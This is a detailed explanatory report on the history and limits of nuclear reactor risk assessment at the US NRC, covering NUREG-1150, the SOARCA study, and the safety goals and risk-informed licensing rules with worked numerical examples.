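At Zion the analysts found a problem that the owner, Commonwealth Edison, could fix. The mean core damage frequency was about 340 per million reactor-years, far higher than at Surry or Sequoyah. A single chain of events accounted for 85% of it, in which a loss of cooling water damages the seals of the main pumps and the reactor then leaks through them. Commonwealth Edison promised better seals, a more reliable supply of cooling water and better procedures, which the analysts calculated would cut the frequency to about 50 per million. Finding this weakness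 was useful even if the estimated total was wrong, as with the check valves that the 1975 team had identified.

### The second review

The NRC set up a special committee of nine, again led by Kouts, to review the second draft. Kastenberg and LeSage were members, so the leaders of all three earlier reviews could judge whether the NRC had addressed their criticisms. Norman Rasmussen, who had directed the 1975 study, also served, as did experts from Germany, Sweden and Britain. The members held public meetings and took about a year to complete the review.

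The committee was less independent than the Lewis group in one respect. Under the NRC's *Charter, Special Committee to Review the Severe Accident Risk Report*, it advised the director of the research office, which had produced the study, and reported to the commissioners through him. However, Kouts briefed the commissioners in person in June 1990, and the NRC published the committee's report. The members said they could not repeat the analyses or establish whether the results were complete or correct. They reviewed the methods and considered whether the conclusions were reasonable, so their approval was not an independent check of the numbers.

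The committee found the treatment of human error especially weak. If a boiling water reactor fails to shut down, operators have a few minutes to inject boron, which stops the nuclear reaction. A Brookhaven team put the chance that they would fail at 2% for Peach Bottom, while a Sandia team put it at 0.01% for Grand Gulf, 200 times lower. Yet the Grand Gulf operators had the harder job, since they had to fetch keys first and the analysts assumed that only two operators would be present, compared with three at Peach Bottom. The documents showed no important difference between the control rooms. The committee wondered how much of the gap came from the choice of method and analysts.

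The study also mostly left out errors of commission, in which operators misunderstand the situation and do something harmful, as they did at Three Mile Island. The committee thought such errors might add as much risk as some of the equipment failures in the model. It wanted fire analyses for all five plants instead of two. It also pointed out that the estimates did not cover the quality of a plant's management or accidents that begin while a reactor is shut down.

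Even so, the committee recommended that the NRC publish a final version as soon as possible instead of asking for another draft. The American Nuclear Society's committee also recommended publishing as soon as possible. In November, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing panel of advisers, issued its *Review of NUREG-1150* (1990). According to the NRC, the panel also favoured publication but warned that only people who thoroughly understood the limitations should use the results.

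The final version of December 1990 contained almost no new analysis. The NRC took account of the promised changes at Zion and rewrote the chapters that discussed the results. It also added a warning to the charts of risk to the public, telling readers to treat estimates at or below one in 10 million per reactor-year with caution because events outside the study might matter more. Taylor sent the commissioners a further volume that summarised the comments on both drafts and included the staff's replies (*Final Version of NUREG-1150, Volume 3*, 1991).

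### The limits the NRC set

Near the front of NUREG-1150, the NRC described the report as a "snapshot in time" of five plants, based on their condition in about March 1988. It said the report was "not the sole basis for making plant-specific or generic regulatory decisions", which also had to take account of existing rules, costs, and other technical and legal considerations. The NRC also listed what it could not measure well, including sabotage, ageing equipment, some human actions, and how seriously a plant's managers took safety.

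The publicity was also more careful than in 1975, when the press release included the one-in-5-billion figure. On January 25, 1991, the NRC sent editors a short notice of the report with the report's introduction attached. The introduction contains the list of limits and gives no risk estimate for any of the five plants. This made misleading headlines less likely, but it also meant that reporters could not learn from the mailing how dangerous the plants were.

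The agency's *Severe Accident Risks* was still in use 24 years after the date of its plant data. In March 2012 it became an exhibit in a hearing on Indian Point, which was not one of the five plants in the report.

### Opinion presented as data

One objection to the whole procedure is that it makes opinion look like data. A panel's estimate has a mean and percentiles, like a failure rate from 10,000 pump tests, but it only summarises what a few people believed.

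The Kouts committee found several cases that support this objection. The panel on pump seals produced a distribution with two sharp, widely separated peaks, although an experiment could have settled the question. Another panel estimated that equipment would fail 70% to 80% of the time if it became hotter than its rated limit, but nobody had calculated how hot it would get. Three experts considered whether a certain pipe would burst from heat. One gave a distribution, and the other two said that the pipe would always burst if it stayed hot enough for long enough. The committee could not see how the analysts had turned those two statements into probabilities. Many experts also had to supply several thousand numbers each, far more than anyone can think about carefully.

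Defenders of elicitation reply that every risk study depends on such judgements, and that earlier analysts made them without disclosing them. The committee largely agreed. It ranked elicitation below experiments and well-tested calculations, but above the usual practice, in which an analyst judges informally and may not record the reasons. The 1975 team made one such judgement when it used a square root for control rods, although this looked like a calculation. Analysts working without an expert panel also produced the 200-fold disagreement about boron, so leaving the judgement to them had not made it more reliable.

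This is a good argument for keeping records, since reviewers could trace Livermore's high earthquake estimates to one person only because Livermore had recorded each expert's weights. But good records do not make the recorded numbers accurate. The training could show whether experts were overconfident about facts in an almanac, but nobody could score their estimates about melting reactor cores. Averaging helps only if the experts' errors are at least partly independent. These experts had heard the same presentations, and many had relied on the same few computer programs, so a mistake in one program could have misled most of a panel in the same direction, much as a common cause can disable several pumps.

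A panel's numbers therefore deserve less trust than a failure rate with the same error band, and the band may well be too narrow. The experts' disagreements are easier to trust. The split over Peach Bottom's shell showed the NRC which experiments would reduce its uncertainty most, and would have done so even if the middle figure of 50% meant very little. But the procedure was slow and expensive, and the committee doubted that anyone would repeat it on this scale for several years. It thought asking experts about single, narrow questions might be more practical.

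## SOARCA: a few scenarios in depth, and the years between studies

After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the NRC recalculated what would happen if attackers caused a severe reactor accident. Its analysts concluded that some older studies had been too pessimistic to show what would probably happen. In 2007 the agency began a similar study of unintentional accidents, the State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA). It published the main technical volume, *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA) Report*, in November 2012.

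The NRC's research staff ran the project with two contractors, Sandia National Laboratories and a firm called dycoda. They asked the nuclear industry for volunteers, and the owners of Peach Bottom and Surry came forward. Both plants had been in the 1975 and 1990 studies.

The SOARCA team chose a few accidents and simulated each one hour by hour, whereas earlier teams had added up the risks of thousands of accident sequences. They used one computer program, MELCOR, to model the reactor and its containment, and another, MACCS2, to model the spread of radioactivity, the evacuation and the cancers caused by the radiation. They also described each accident to senior operators at the two plants and drew up a timeline of what the operators would do.

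### Choosing accidents by frequency

The team used core damage frequency to choose which accidents to study because, as the NRC's *SOARCA Process, Step 1* explains, the fuel has to be damaged before much radioactivity can escape. Ideally, the team would have chosen the accidents that contributed most to the risk of death, but that would have required an up-to-date Level 3 PRA, which estimates deaths as well as core damage, and none was available.

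For accidents that start inside the plant, the analysts first dropped every sequence with a frequency below one in 100 million per reactor-year. This removed 4% of the core damage frequency at Peach Bottom and 7% at Surry. They sorted the remaining sequences into groups with similar timing and equipment failures, and kept groups with a frequency of at least one in a million per reactor-year. The cut-off was one in 10 million for accidents that would bypass the containment or break it early, because these could do more harm. Fewer models existed for earthquakes, floods and fires, so the staff estimated those frequencies by judgement.

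Most of the chosen accidents were station blackouts, in which a plant loses all its alternating-current power. In a long-term blackout, batteries keep some equipment running for a few hours. In a short-term blackout, the batteries fail too. The team assumed that an earthquake had caused each blackout.

SOARCA analysed every accident twice. In one case operators successfully used the portable pumps and generators that the NRC had required after 2001, and in the other they did not. SOARCA didn't estimate how likely operators were to succeed, so the credit it gave this equipment was open to dispute. The table shows the results for the second case.

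| Accident | Core damage accidents per million reactor-years | Hours until radioactivity escapes | Chance of a fatal cancer for a person within 10 miles, if the accident happens | Yearly risk of such a cancer, per billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surry, long-term blackout | 20 | 45 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.7 |
| Surry, short-term blackout | 2 | 25 | 1 in 11,000 | 0.1 |
| Surry, short-term blackout with a burst steam generator tube | 0.4 | 3.5 | 1 in 3,300 | 0.1 |
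| Surry, pipe break outside the containment | 0.03 | 13 | 1 in 3,300 | 0.009 |
| Peach Bottom, long-term blackout | 3 | 20 | 1 in 11,000 | 0.3 |
| Peach Bottom, short-term blackout | 0.3 | 8 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.06 |

(The last column differs slightly from the product of the others because the NRC rounded its figures.)

The pipe break at Surry and the short-term blackout at Peach Bottom were both below the cut-offs, but the team kept them because earlier studies had found them important. The pipe break at first seemed frequent enough to qualify, because the NRC thought Surry's owner had estimated its frequency at 0.7 per million. During site visits in 2011, the staff learned that this estimate was for a smaller leak, and that the owner's estimate for the full break was 0.03 per million. An electrical failure at Peach Bottom also fell below the cut-off when analysts corrected a simplified assumption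 in the NRC's model. Corrections can change the frequency estimates used for screening by a factor of twenty.

Detailed simulation did correct at least one old belief. Analysts had expected a burst steam generator tube to cause a large, early release, because it lets radioactive material bypass the containment. In the simulation, a much larger pipe inside the containment broke soon afterwards, and most of the radioactive material stayed there. The NRC cautioned that this might not be true of all pressurised water reactors.

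### What the cut-offs leave out

A rare accident can carry much of the risk if it does enough harm. In 1982 Sandia had studied where to build reactors and assumed, as its worst case, that all safety systems failed and the containment was lost after an hour and a half. The SOARCA team put this release, called SST1, into its own model of Surry. People within 10 miles then had a one in 100 chance of a fatal cancer. The long-term blackout has the largest risk in the table, 0.7 per billion per year. An accident like SST1 would equal it at a frequency of only

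(0.7/1,000,000,000) ÷ (1/100) = 0.07/1,000,000 per reactor-year

or once in 14 million reactor-years. Such an accident would be below both cut-offs.

The team considered several ways in which a containment might fail early and found that research had ruled them out. It also left out extreme earthquakes that would break the containment and damage the core together, because too little was known about how large a hole they would make. At Surry, the NRC put the frequency of shaking at three-quarters of the force of gravity between one in a million and one in 10 million per year. It estimated that the ground would sink by four to eight inches, but did not work out what that would do to the pipes entering the containment. If the frequency is one in a million, only 7% of such earthquakes would have to cause a release like SST1 to match the risk from the long-term blackout.

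The NRC excluded four other kinds of accident:

- Accidents at several reactors on one site, because the agency applied its safety goals to each reactor separately.
- Accidents while a reactor is shut down or at low power, when the containment may be open but the fuel produces less heat.
- Accidents in the pools that hold used fuel, which it considered unlikely after recent safety improvements.
- Attacks, because the details might help an attacker.

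In March 2011, when the outside review of SOARCA was nearly finished, three reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi. Workers ran a temporary power cable to a pump at Unit 2, and minutes later an explosion at Unit 1 damaged the cable. An analyst who models one reactor at a time cannot find failures that one reactor causes at another.

The NRC added an appendix that compared the accident with its simulations of Peach Bottom. The simulations had underestimated how long one cooling system would run. It ran for about five hours in the simulated long-term blackout, but for 70 hours at Fukushima's Unit 2 and 21 hours at Unit 3. The team had also assumed, too optimistically, that crews with outside help could flood the reactor building within 48 hours, so it stopped counting releases then. At Fukushima the crews could not flood the buildings, and large releases continued after 48 hours.

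SOARCA therefore has no figure for the total risk of either plant. The NRC compared the cancer risk from each accident with its safety goal of two in a million per year for people near a plant. It acknowledged that the comparison was "necessarily incomplete", since the goal covers all accidents, but argued that many risks as small as these would still add up to less than the goal. That argument assumes that the missing accidents resemble the ones in the study.

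The SST1 figure gives a firmer argument. Even if every accident at Surry were that bad, the plant would reach the goal's limit only at 200 core damage accidents per million reactor-years, or one every 5,000 reactor-years. The highest mean estimate for Surry in NUREG-1150 was about 240 per million, most of it from the disputed earthquake figures. At that rate, more than four-fifths of the accidents would have to be as bad as SST1 to exceed the goal. The NRC's conclusion about an individual's cancer risk is therefore fairly secure, but it does not cover the cost of contaminated land, which the team did not report.

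### Reviewers who arrived in time

For SOARCA, the NRC brought in eleven outside specialists while its analysts could still change their work, whereas the Lewis group had reported almost three years after the Reactor Safety Study came out. The SOARCA reviewers received drafts and met the project's staff five times between July 2009 and December 2011. The staff answered the reviewers' open comments in writing in July 2011. In January 2012 each reviewer wrote a separate final letter, so that nobody had to compromise on wording, and the NRC published the letters with its replies. The letters run to 87 pages, and readers have to work out where the reviewers agreed. The public had a month to comment on the draft report, in February 2012.

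The review was better timed, but its panel was less balanced. The project team chose the reviewers, and seven of the eleven worked for engineering or consulting firms. The others came from the Electric Power Research Institute, a French nuclear safety institute and two universities. None represented a group critical of nuclear power, and the panel had no published critic like Frank von Hippel, who was in the Lewis group. Such specialists can find technical errors, but their approval would do less to persuade a sceptic than that of a more balanced panel.

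### A brochure for the public

The Lewis group had wanted any comparison of reactor accidents with everyday risks to appear separately from the technical study. For SOARCA, the NRC wrote a plain-language brochure as well as the technical report. It was already drafting the brochure two months before Fukushima, when Schaperow (2011) sent colleagues a marked-up version in an internal e-mail, *SOARCA NUREG/BR*. Readers can check the revised edition of December 2012, the NRC's *Modeling Potential Reactor Accident Consequences*, against the technical report.

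| Claim in the brochure | Technical report | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The accidents cause essentially no deaths during or shortly afterwards | A yearly individual risk of about one in 100 trillion for the pipe break, and zero for the rest | Agrees |
| The yearly cancer risk within 10 miles is between about one in a billion and one in 100 billion | The same figures, with slightly less rounding | Agrees, and both warn readers to be cautious about estimates below one in 10 million |
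| The cancer risk is millions of times lower than the general US risk | The same | Agrees, though it sets single accidents against every cause of cancer |
| Operators who use the available equipment successfully can prevent melting, or delay or reduce releases | The same, with a statement that the NRC did not determine how likely success was | Lacks that statement |
| Releases are much smaller than in "earlier studies" | Much smaller than SST1, the worst of five releases in the 1982 study | Broader than the evidence |
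| SOARCA's conclusions "remain valid" after Fukushima | Too little information for firm conclusions about the comparison | Stronger, although the brochure repeats the caution |

Using SST1 as the comparison may exaggerate the improvement. In the 1982 study, the second-worst release also caused no early deaths at typical plants. The improvement also shrinks with distance. At Peach Bottom, the cancer risk after the short-term blackout was 16 times lower than with SST1 for people within 10 miles, but only 2.4 times lower for those within 50 miles. The brochure mentions that the difference shrinks but doesn't give these numbers.

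The brochure also leaves out the figure that somebody living near a plant might want most, the chance of a fatal cancer if the accident happens. The technical report gives both this chance and the yearly risk. The brochure gives only the yearly risk, so its readers see "1 in 100 billion" for the pipe break but not 1 in 3,300. The yearly risk is so much lower mostly because the accident is rare. At 1 in 3,300, an accident that exposed 100,000 people would cause about 30 fatal cancers, but neither document presents the results as numbers of deaths.

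The brochure also lists fewer exclusions. In it, the NRC explained that it had not studied accidents at several reactors at once. It did not mention leaving out attacks, earthquakes strong enough to break the containment, or accidents during shutdown, and it mentioned used-fuel pools only in a passage about Fukushima.

Even so, the NRC avoided the worst mistake of the 1975 study, whose Executive Summary left cancer deaths out of its charts. The brochure gives the cancer risk for every accident, compares it with cancer risk from other causes, and has a section on the limits of that comparison. It is also more candid about iodine releases than the technical report's summary, which puts typical releases at 0.5% to 2% of the reactor's stock, with the pipe break at Surry as the only exception, while the brochure lists 12% for the short-term blackout at Peach Bottom.

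Neither document gives error bands for the cancer risks, the weakness that had most troubled reviewers since the 1970s. The team varied some assumptions one at a time and left a full uncertainty analysis for later.

### The timetable of the three studies

| Study | Main dates | Years since the previous study |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study | Begun in summer 1972, published October 1975 | – |
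| NUREG-1150 | Drafts in February 1987 and June 1989, final version December 1990 | 15 |
| SOARCA | Begun in 2007, published November 2012 | 22 |

Even a new study contains old information. The NRC chose which accidents SOARCA would examine, and estimated their frequencies, from what it knew in 2005, seven years before publication.

After the main report, the uncertainty analyses took another decade. *SOARCA Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station Long-Term Station Blackout Uncertainty Analysis*, by Ghosh, Mattie and colleagues, describes the first, which covered a single accident and varied 21 quantities in the model of the plant and 20 groups of quantities in the model of the consequences. Two more followed, for Surry and for Sequoyah in Tennessee, according to Wagner's *An Overview of the State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Uncertainty Assessment Accident Progression Insights*. The NRC published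 a joint summary, *Summary of the Uncertainty Analyses for the State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses Project* (Ghosh, Bixler and colleagues, 2022). When the NRC planned this work in 2012, it excluded uncertainty about how often the accidents happen, so an error band from the Peach Bottom analysis covers only what follows after the accident begins.

Gaps of 15 and 22 years were tolerable partly because the reactors stayed much the same. Analysts who returned to Surry and Peach Bottom in 2007 were studying the same basic machines as Rasmussen's team, whereas a new AI model may replace the one under study within months. Most of the changes at the plants also made them safer. The NRC credited the fall in core damage frequencies to better maintenance, modifications prompted by earlier risk studies, and new rules on blackouts and failures to shut down. An old estimate was therefore more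 likely to overstate the risk than to understate it. In its *Frequently Asked Questions About State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA)*, the NRC added that limited knowledge had biased even the older "best estimates" towards pessimism.

But some changes raised the estimated risk. Owners had increased the power of their reactors and left fuel in them for longer, which altered the radioactive material inside. Scientists had also raised their estimates of how much cancer a given dose of radiation causes. Overestimates can also waste money, since an official who still relied on the 1975 figure for Peach Bottom in 1989 might have spent it on problems that the owner had already fixed.

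### Keeping the plant models current

Between national studies, most updating happens at individual plants. The National Research Council reported that no rule requires owners of existing American plants to update their PRAs regularly, but that most do so about every three years. To use a PRA to support a licence renewal or a change to the licence, an owner has to show that it is current. Owners of plants licensed under the newer rules must update theirs regularly.

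The NRC also has its own risk model of every plant, called a Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) model. Its staff compare these with the owners' models, then either correct their own or record the disagreement. For example, the NRC's model of Surry estimated that core damage after a spontaneous tube rupture would occur 0.5 times per million reactor-years, while the owner's model estimated once. Both gave almost the same chance that a rupture would lead to core damage, so the comparison showed that they disagreed about how often tubes rupture, which operating records can help to settle.

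These updates mostly cover the part of the risk that analysts understand best. According to the National Research Council, most owners' models stop at core damage or shortly after, and only a few include floods from outside the plant or accidents during shutdown. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews an owner's model in detail only when the owner uses it to request certain licence changes.

Frequent updates do little to correct a risk model that omits a scenario. In Japan, plant owners updated the PRAs for their licence renewals every five years, but these covered only faults inside the plant, so TEPCO would have learned nothing about tsunamis even from monthly updates. In 2006 the regulator asked owners to review their earthquake protection under a new guideline, and they had not finished by March 2011. Japanese engineers published a draft method for estimating tsunami probabilities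 in 2009 and the final version in 2011.

The NRC usually reconsidered what its models covered only after an accident or an attack. Three Mile Island led to NUREG-1150, and the 2001 attacks led to the work behind SOARCA. After Fukushima, the NRC began a new study of used-fuel pools, and in September 2011 the commissioners ordered a full Level 3 PRA of an entire site, including accidents at several reactors at once.

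Because SOARCA's computer models already existed, the NRC could use them for its 2014 study of an earthquake at a used-fuel pool and its 2018 work on filtered vents for containments like Peach Bottom's. The full-site study of the Vogtle plant in Georgia went more slowly. The commissioners had allowed four years for it, but in 2014 the National Research Council reported that the staff expected to need several more.

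## What risk numbers were allowed to decide: the NRC's safety goals and risk-informed rules

In January 1979 the NRC barred its staff from using the Reactor Safety Study's probabilities as the main basis for regulatory decisions. Nineteen years later it published numerical guidelines on how much risk a plant's owner could add by changing the plant's licence. In between, the agency had to decide how much risk from a reactor is acceptable, which no risk study can determine.

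The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's standing panel of advisers, recommended numerical safety goals in May 1979, seven weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island. It sent the commissioners a trial version in October 1980, according to the NRC's August 2025 history of the goals, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. The committee treated choosing the limits as a mainly social and political task and estimating the risks as a technical one.

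The committee chose its limits by comparing nuclear power with coal. It cited an estimate that pollution from a coal plant kills 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, slightly more electricity than a large reactor generates in a year. It proposed that a nuclear plant should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, and preferably fewer than two. Unlike the NRC's final goals, its proposal also gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. It raised the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so an accident with 1,000 early deaths would count as about 4,000.

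The NRC held two workshops in 1981, published its proposed goals in 1982 and began a two-year trial in 1983. During the trial it barred the use of the goals in licensing and any argument about them in its hearings. The staff compared several past decisions with the goals and found them generally consistent, but this finding depended on how one applied the goals and treated the uncertainties.

### One-tenth of one percent

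The commissioners adopted the final safety goals in August 1986. They stated two goals in words and set two numerical objectives. The first goal was that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to any individual's life or health. The second was that its risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of competing ways to generate electricity. Under the numerical objectives, an average person living within a mile of a plant should face a risk of dying soon after a reactor accident of no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

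The Reactor Safety Study's summary had counted about 112,000 accidental deaths a year among some 200 million Americans, or a little over 5 in 10,000. The limit for early deaths is therefore about

5/10,000 per year × 1/1,000 = 5/10,000,000 per year

Suppose 1,000 people live within a mile of a plant, and other accidents kill one of them every two years on average. A plant at the limit would kill one every 2,000 years. The background rate of cancer deaths is about 2 in 1,000 a year, so the limit for cancer is two in a million a year, the figure the NRC later used in SOARCA.

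No calculation can show that 0.1% is the right share. Many industry commenters wanted 1%. The commissioners explained that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant, but 0.1% was low enough for people near a plant to have no special concern.

The 1983 version of the cancer objective averaged risk over everyone within 50 miles. Many of those people would receive little radiation, which lowered the average, so shrinking the radius to ten miles made the objective stricter. But the objective still does not account for how many people live within that radius. A plant at the limit would cause, on average, one cancer death every 50 years among 10,000 residents and two a year among a million, even though each person's risk would be the same.

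The goals also exclude sabotage, because the commissioners saw no basis for measuring its risk. Nor do the goals limit land contamination. The staff raised that issue in 1997 and 2000, and again after Fukushima. In 2013 the commissioners chose to update their cost-benefit guidance instead of considering a new policy on property damage.

### From the neighbours to the reactor core

Checking a plant against the health objectives requires a Level 3 PRA, the least precise kind, and few plants have a recent one. The NRC therefore adopted two substitutes that are easier to estimate. One is the core damage frequency, with a benchmark of one in 10,000 per reactor-year. The other is the frequency of a large early release, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate. Its benchmark is one in 100,000 per reactor-year.

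Dividing each health objective by its benchmark shows how bad an accident could be without breaking the objective:

Early deaths: (5/10,000,000) ÷ (1/100,000) = 0.05

Cancer deaths: (2/1,000,000) ÷ (1/10,000) = 0.02

A plant at the benchmark for large early releases meets the early death objective if such a release would give the average person within a mile no more than a 5% chance of early death. A plant at the core damage benchmark meets the cancer objective if the average accident would give people within ten miles no more than a 2% chance of a fatal cancer. In the SOARCA team's model of Surry, that chance was 1% even for SST1, the worst release in Sandia's 1982 study. The core damage benchmark therefore seems strict enough to meet the cancer objective, provided that the estimated frequency is right.

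The one-in-10,000 figure is older than this justification. The advisory committee proposed it as a goal in 1980, partly because it doubted that anyone could demonstrate a much lower frequency with high confidence, given earthquakes, sabotage and other causes of multiple failures. An industry group, the Atomic Industrial Forum, proposed the same figure so that an accident like Three Mile Island would happen only once in several decades. The benchmark thus reflected what analysts could demonstrate and what the industry could tolerate, as well as the risk to people living near reactors.

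Another number proved unusable. In 1986 the commissioners suggested that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but they didn't define "large". The staff spent years trying to define it and concluded in 1993 that any definition would make the limit far stricter than the health objectives, so the commissioners let them stop.

In 1990 the commissioners called the core damage benchmark very useful for judging regulations meant to prevent accidents. But they decided PRA was still too uncertain for numerical objectives to serve as licensing standards. Compliance with the ordinary engineering rules remained the usual evidence that a plant was safe enough.

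### The 1995 policy and the guide

In 1988 the NRC asked reactor owners to look for weak points in their plants, and by 1995 most had completed a PRA of some kind. In August 1995 the commissioners issued a policy statement in favour of using PRA more in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed. They wanted it to complement the existing engineering rules rather than replace them. The staff were to use it to remove requirements that were stricter than necessary and, where appropriate, to justify new ones. The commissioners also wanted the analyses to be realistic and the supporting data public.

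Regulatory Guide 1.174, first published in 1998, applies this policy to owners who want to change a plant's design or operation in ways that need NRC approval. The current version is the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). It is guidance, so owners may propose another method. A change should satisfy five principles:

1. It complies with existing regulations, unless the owner asks for an exemption.
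2. It is consistent with defence in depth, the practice of providing several layers of protection.
3. It keeps sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the safety goals.
5. The owner monitors its effects.

Only the fourth principle has numerical limits. The NRC divides proposed increases in risk into three regions and expects owners to check both measures. All figures in the table are accidents per million reactor-years.

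| Region | Increase in core damage | Increase in large early releases | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | Less than 1 | Less than 0.1 | Considers it without a calculated total, but expects the owner to look for ways to reduce the risk if the total may be far above the benchmark |
| II | 1 to 10 | 0.1 to 1 | Considers it only if the owner can reasonably show that total core damage is below 100 and total large early releases are below 10 |
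| I | More than 10 | More than 1 | Does not normally consider it |

### One request worked through

Suppose a plant has a core damage frequency of 5 in 100,000 per year, or 50 per million reactor-years. Its owner wants permission to keep an emergency diesel generator out of service for longer repairs, which would add ten days of downtime a year. While the generator is out, the core damage frequency rises to 200 per million. Averaged over the year, the change adds

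(200 − 50)/1,000,000 × 10/365 ≈ 4/1,000,000 per year

This falls in Region II, so the NRC would look at the total. The new total is 54 per million, well below 100. If one core damage accident in ten leads to a large early release, the frequency of large early releases rises from 5.0 to 5.4 per million. That increase is also in Region II, and the total is below the limit of 10.

The result would be different if the request concerned a valve that closes off a pipe leading out of the containment building. The same four extra accidents per million might then all cause large early releases, which would be four times the most the NRC would normally consider.

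The total of 54 also needs checking. The NRC compares mean values with its limits. If the owner's 50 were a median with an error factor of 10, the mean would be about 133 and the plant would already exceed the benchmark. The NRC also intends the limits for a study that covers all hazards, both at full power and during shutdown. If the owner's study covers only faults inside the plant, the total would reach 100 once the missing hazards added 46 per million. NUREG-1150's higher estimate for earthquakes alone at Surry was more than twice that. The missing generator would also matter most in an earthquake that cuts the plant off from the grid, so leaving out earthquakes could make both the total and the increase too low.

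Annual averages can also hide temporary increases in risk. During those ten days the plant would run at twice the core damage benchmark. NRC staff pointed out in 1998 that the health objectives are annual averages too, and suggested that a separate goal for short periods of higher risk might be appropriate.

Even if the numbers are acceptable, the request must satisfy the other four principles. Complying with existing regulations is usually the simplest. The NRC lists seven considerations for defence in depth, and several apply here. The owner must show that no single cause could easily disable the remaining generator along with the other safeguards, and that the new arrangement does not make human error much more likely. The owner might offer to connect a portable generator during repairs. The NRC accepts such measures but prefers built-in equipment, so the owner would have to justify relying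 on a crew to follow a procedure correctly.

The NRC values defence in depth partly because it may protect against failures that nobody has foreseen and that PRAs therefore omit. These are the scenarios in Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row. An extra independent layer can help with some of them even if nobody can estimate their probability.

A safety margin is the gap between what equipment can withstand and what an accident would subject it to. The owner must show that the plant still meets the engineering codes and the acceptance criteria in its safety analysis, or that any revised criteria leave enough margin for errors in the data.

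Finally, the owner has to monitor the equipment after the change. Suppose the PRA assumes that a generator fails to start once in 100 attempts, and it then fails three times in 50. If the assumption were right, the chance of three or more failures would be only about 1.4%, so the owner should investigate and probably revise the estimate. Monitoring can correct figures like this within a few years, but it cannot confirm a total of 54 core damage accidents per million reactor-years.

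### Risk-informed and risk-based decisions

In a risk-based decision, officials use only the estimate. They would approve the longer repairs because 4 is below 10 and 54 is below 100. In a risk-informed decision, they weigh the estimate with other considerations, so the NRC could refuse the same request because the two generators share a fuel supply.

Discretion can also help the owner. The NRC describes the lines between its regions as "intentionally blurry". An owner whose change adds 11 accidents per million could argue that the model overstates the risk, or that the change has benefits the model leaves out. The closer a result is to a line, the more closely the NRC's engineers and managers examine it.

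The NRC applies its risk guidelines most strictly where it lets owners approve some of their own changes without official review. If the estimated risk of such a change exceeds the guidelines, the owner may not justify it privately and go ahead, but can submit the case to the NRC.

The agency also considered how much risk owners should be able to add overall, and chose to allow only small increases because the estimates were uncertain and new safety problems kept appearing even in a mature industry. In theory, it could have let owners remove any safeguard not needed for "adequate protection", the minimum that the law requires regardless of cost.

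### Who set the limits and who did the calculations

The commissioners set the safety goals after consulting the advisory committee, the industry, public interest groups and the public. The staff derived the working limits from those goals. Plant owners calculate the risks of their plants and of the changes they request. The NRC uses its own SPAR models when it reviews those requests, according to the National Research Council.

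One reason to separate estimating a risk from setting its limit is that analysts who choose the limit after seeing the estimate can always choose one that the plant meets. The two tasks also need different kinds of authority. A seismologist may know best how often the ground will shake, but has no special standing to decide how much risk a plant's neighbours should bear. The 1975 study mixed the two tasks by comparing its estimates with everyday risks. With a published goal, an owner can report a risk of 54 per million without also having to argue that it is acceptable. The same issue arises when an AI company tests its own models against a risk threshold that it set itself.

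Setting the limits was never completely separate from calculating the risks. The advisory committee chose its core damage figure partly based on what analysts could demonstrate. Owners also have a financial interest in the results they calculate, so the usefulness of a limit set by someone else depends on how well the NRC checks their work.

### Should the number decide?

Consistency is a good reason to make risk numbers more binding. In 1990 the commissioners complained that some staff interpreted the siting rules' term "credible" accident more strictly than the guideline for large releases. Fixed limits would reduce such differences and let plant owners know in advance which requests would succeed. Officials would also find it harder to make exceptions under pressure.

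Another reason is cost. By 1990 the NRC had found that a sample of plants did better than the health objectives required. The commissioners said this might or might not mean the regulations were too strict. If they were, owners were paying for safeguards that did little for the public.

But current practice already makes it easier to relax a requirement than to impose one. To order an improvement beyond adequate protection, the NRC has to show that it would substantially increase safety and justify the cost. Its guidelines treat a reduction of at least 100 core damage accidents per million reactor-years as clearly substantial. A plant at 50 per million can't achieve that, so officials have to make a case for a smaller reduction. The plant's owner, meanwhile, can apply for a change that would add four core damage accidents per million reactor-years.

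A binding limit would also encourage owners to game it. An owner who wants to add 20 accidents per million could split the change into five requests that each add four, all within Region II. The NRC therefore tracks the cumulative effect of changes. It also restricts how owners combine changes in one request. For example, they should not offset an increase in risk from fairly common events with a reduction in risk from rare ones such as earthquakes, whose estimates are less certain.

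Owners can also revise the model. The Union of Concerned Scientists compared two Tennessee plants, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, which share an owner and a basic design. Watts Bar's estimated accident risk was at first about 13 times Sequoyah's, but only twice as high after recalculation. The first estimate may have contained honest mistakes, so the change does not prove manipulation. But the ratio changed by a factor of more than six, while the diesel generator request would raise the plant's total by only 8%. The group also argued that the backup shutdown system in General Electric reactors had been much less reliable in practice than in the risk assessments.

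Fukushima is stronger evidence against basing decisions on a total risk estimate alone. TEPCO's estimate, which left out earthquakes and tsunamis, was a hundred times lower than the NRC's benchmark. An official applying that benchmark as a risk-based rule would have passed the plant.

The guide deals with part of this problem by relying more on the estimated change in risk than on the total, since errors shared by the before and after estimates partly cancel. For the smallest increases, the owner doesn't have to calculate a total. Comparing estimates doesn't help if the proposed change weakens protection against a hazard that the model omits, which is a good reason to keep the non-numerical tests. A limit is therefore more useful for stopping a risky proposal, or sending it for closer review, than for approving one automatically.

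### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to license reactors faster. In March 2026 the agency finalised Part 53, new licensing rules intended mainly for advanced reactors. Under the older rules, PRA mostly supplements other analysis, but Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* describes it as central to Part 53, where it affects safety classification, emergency planning and security.

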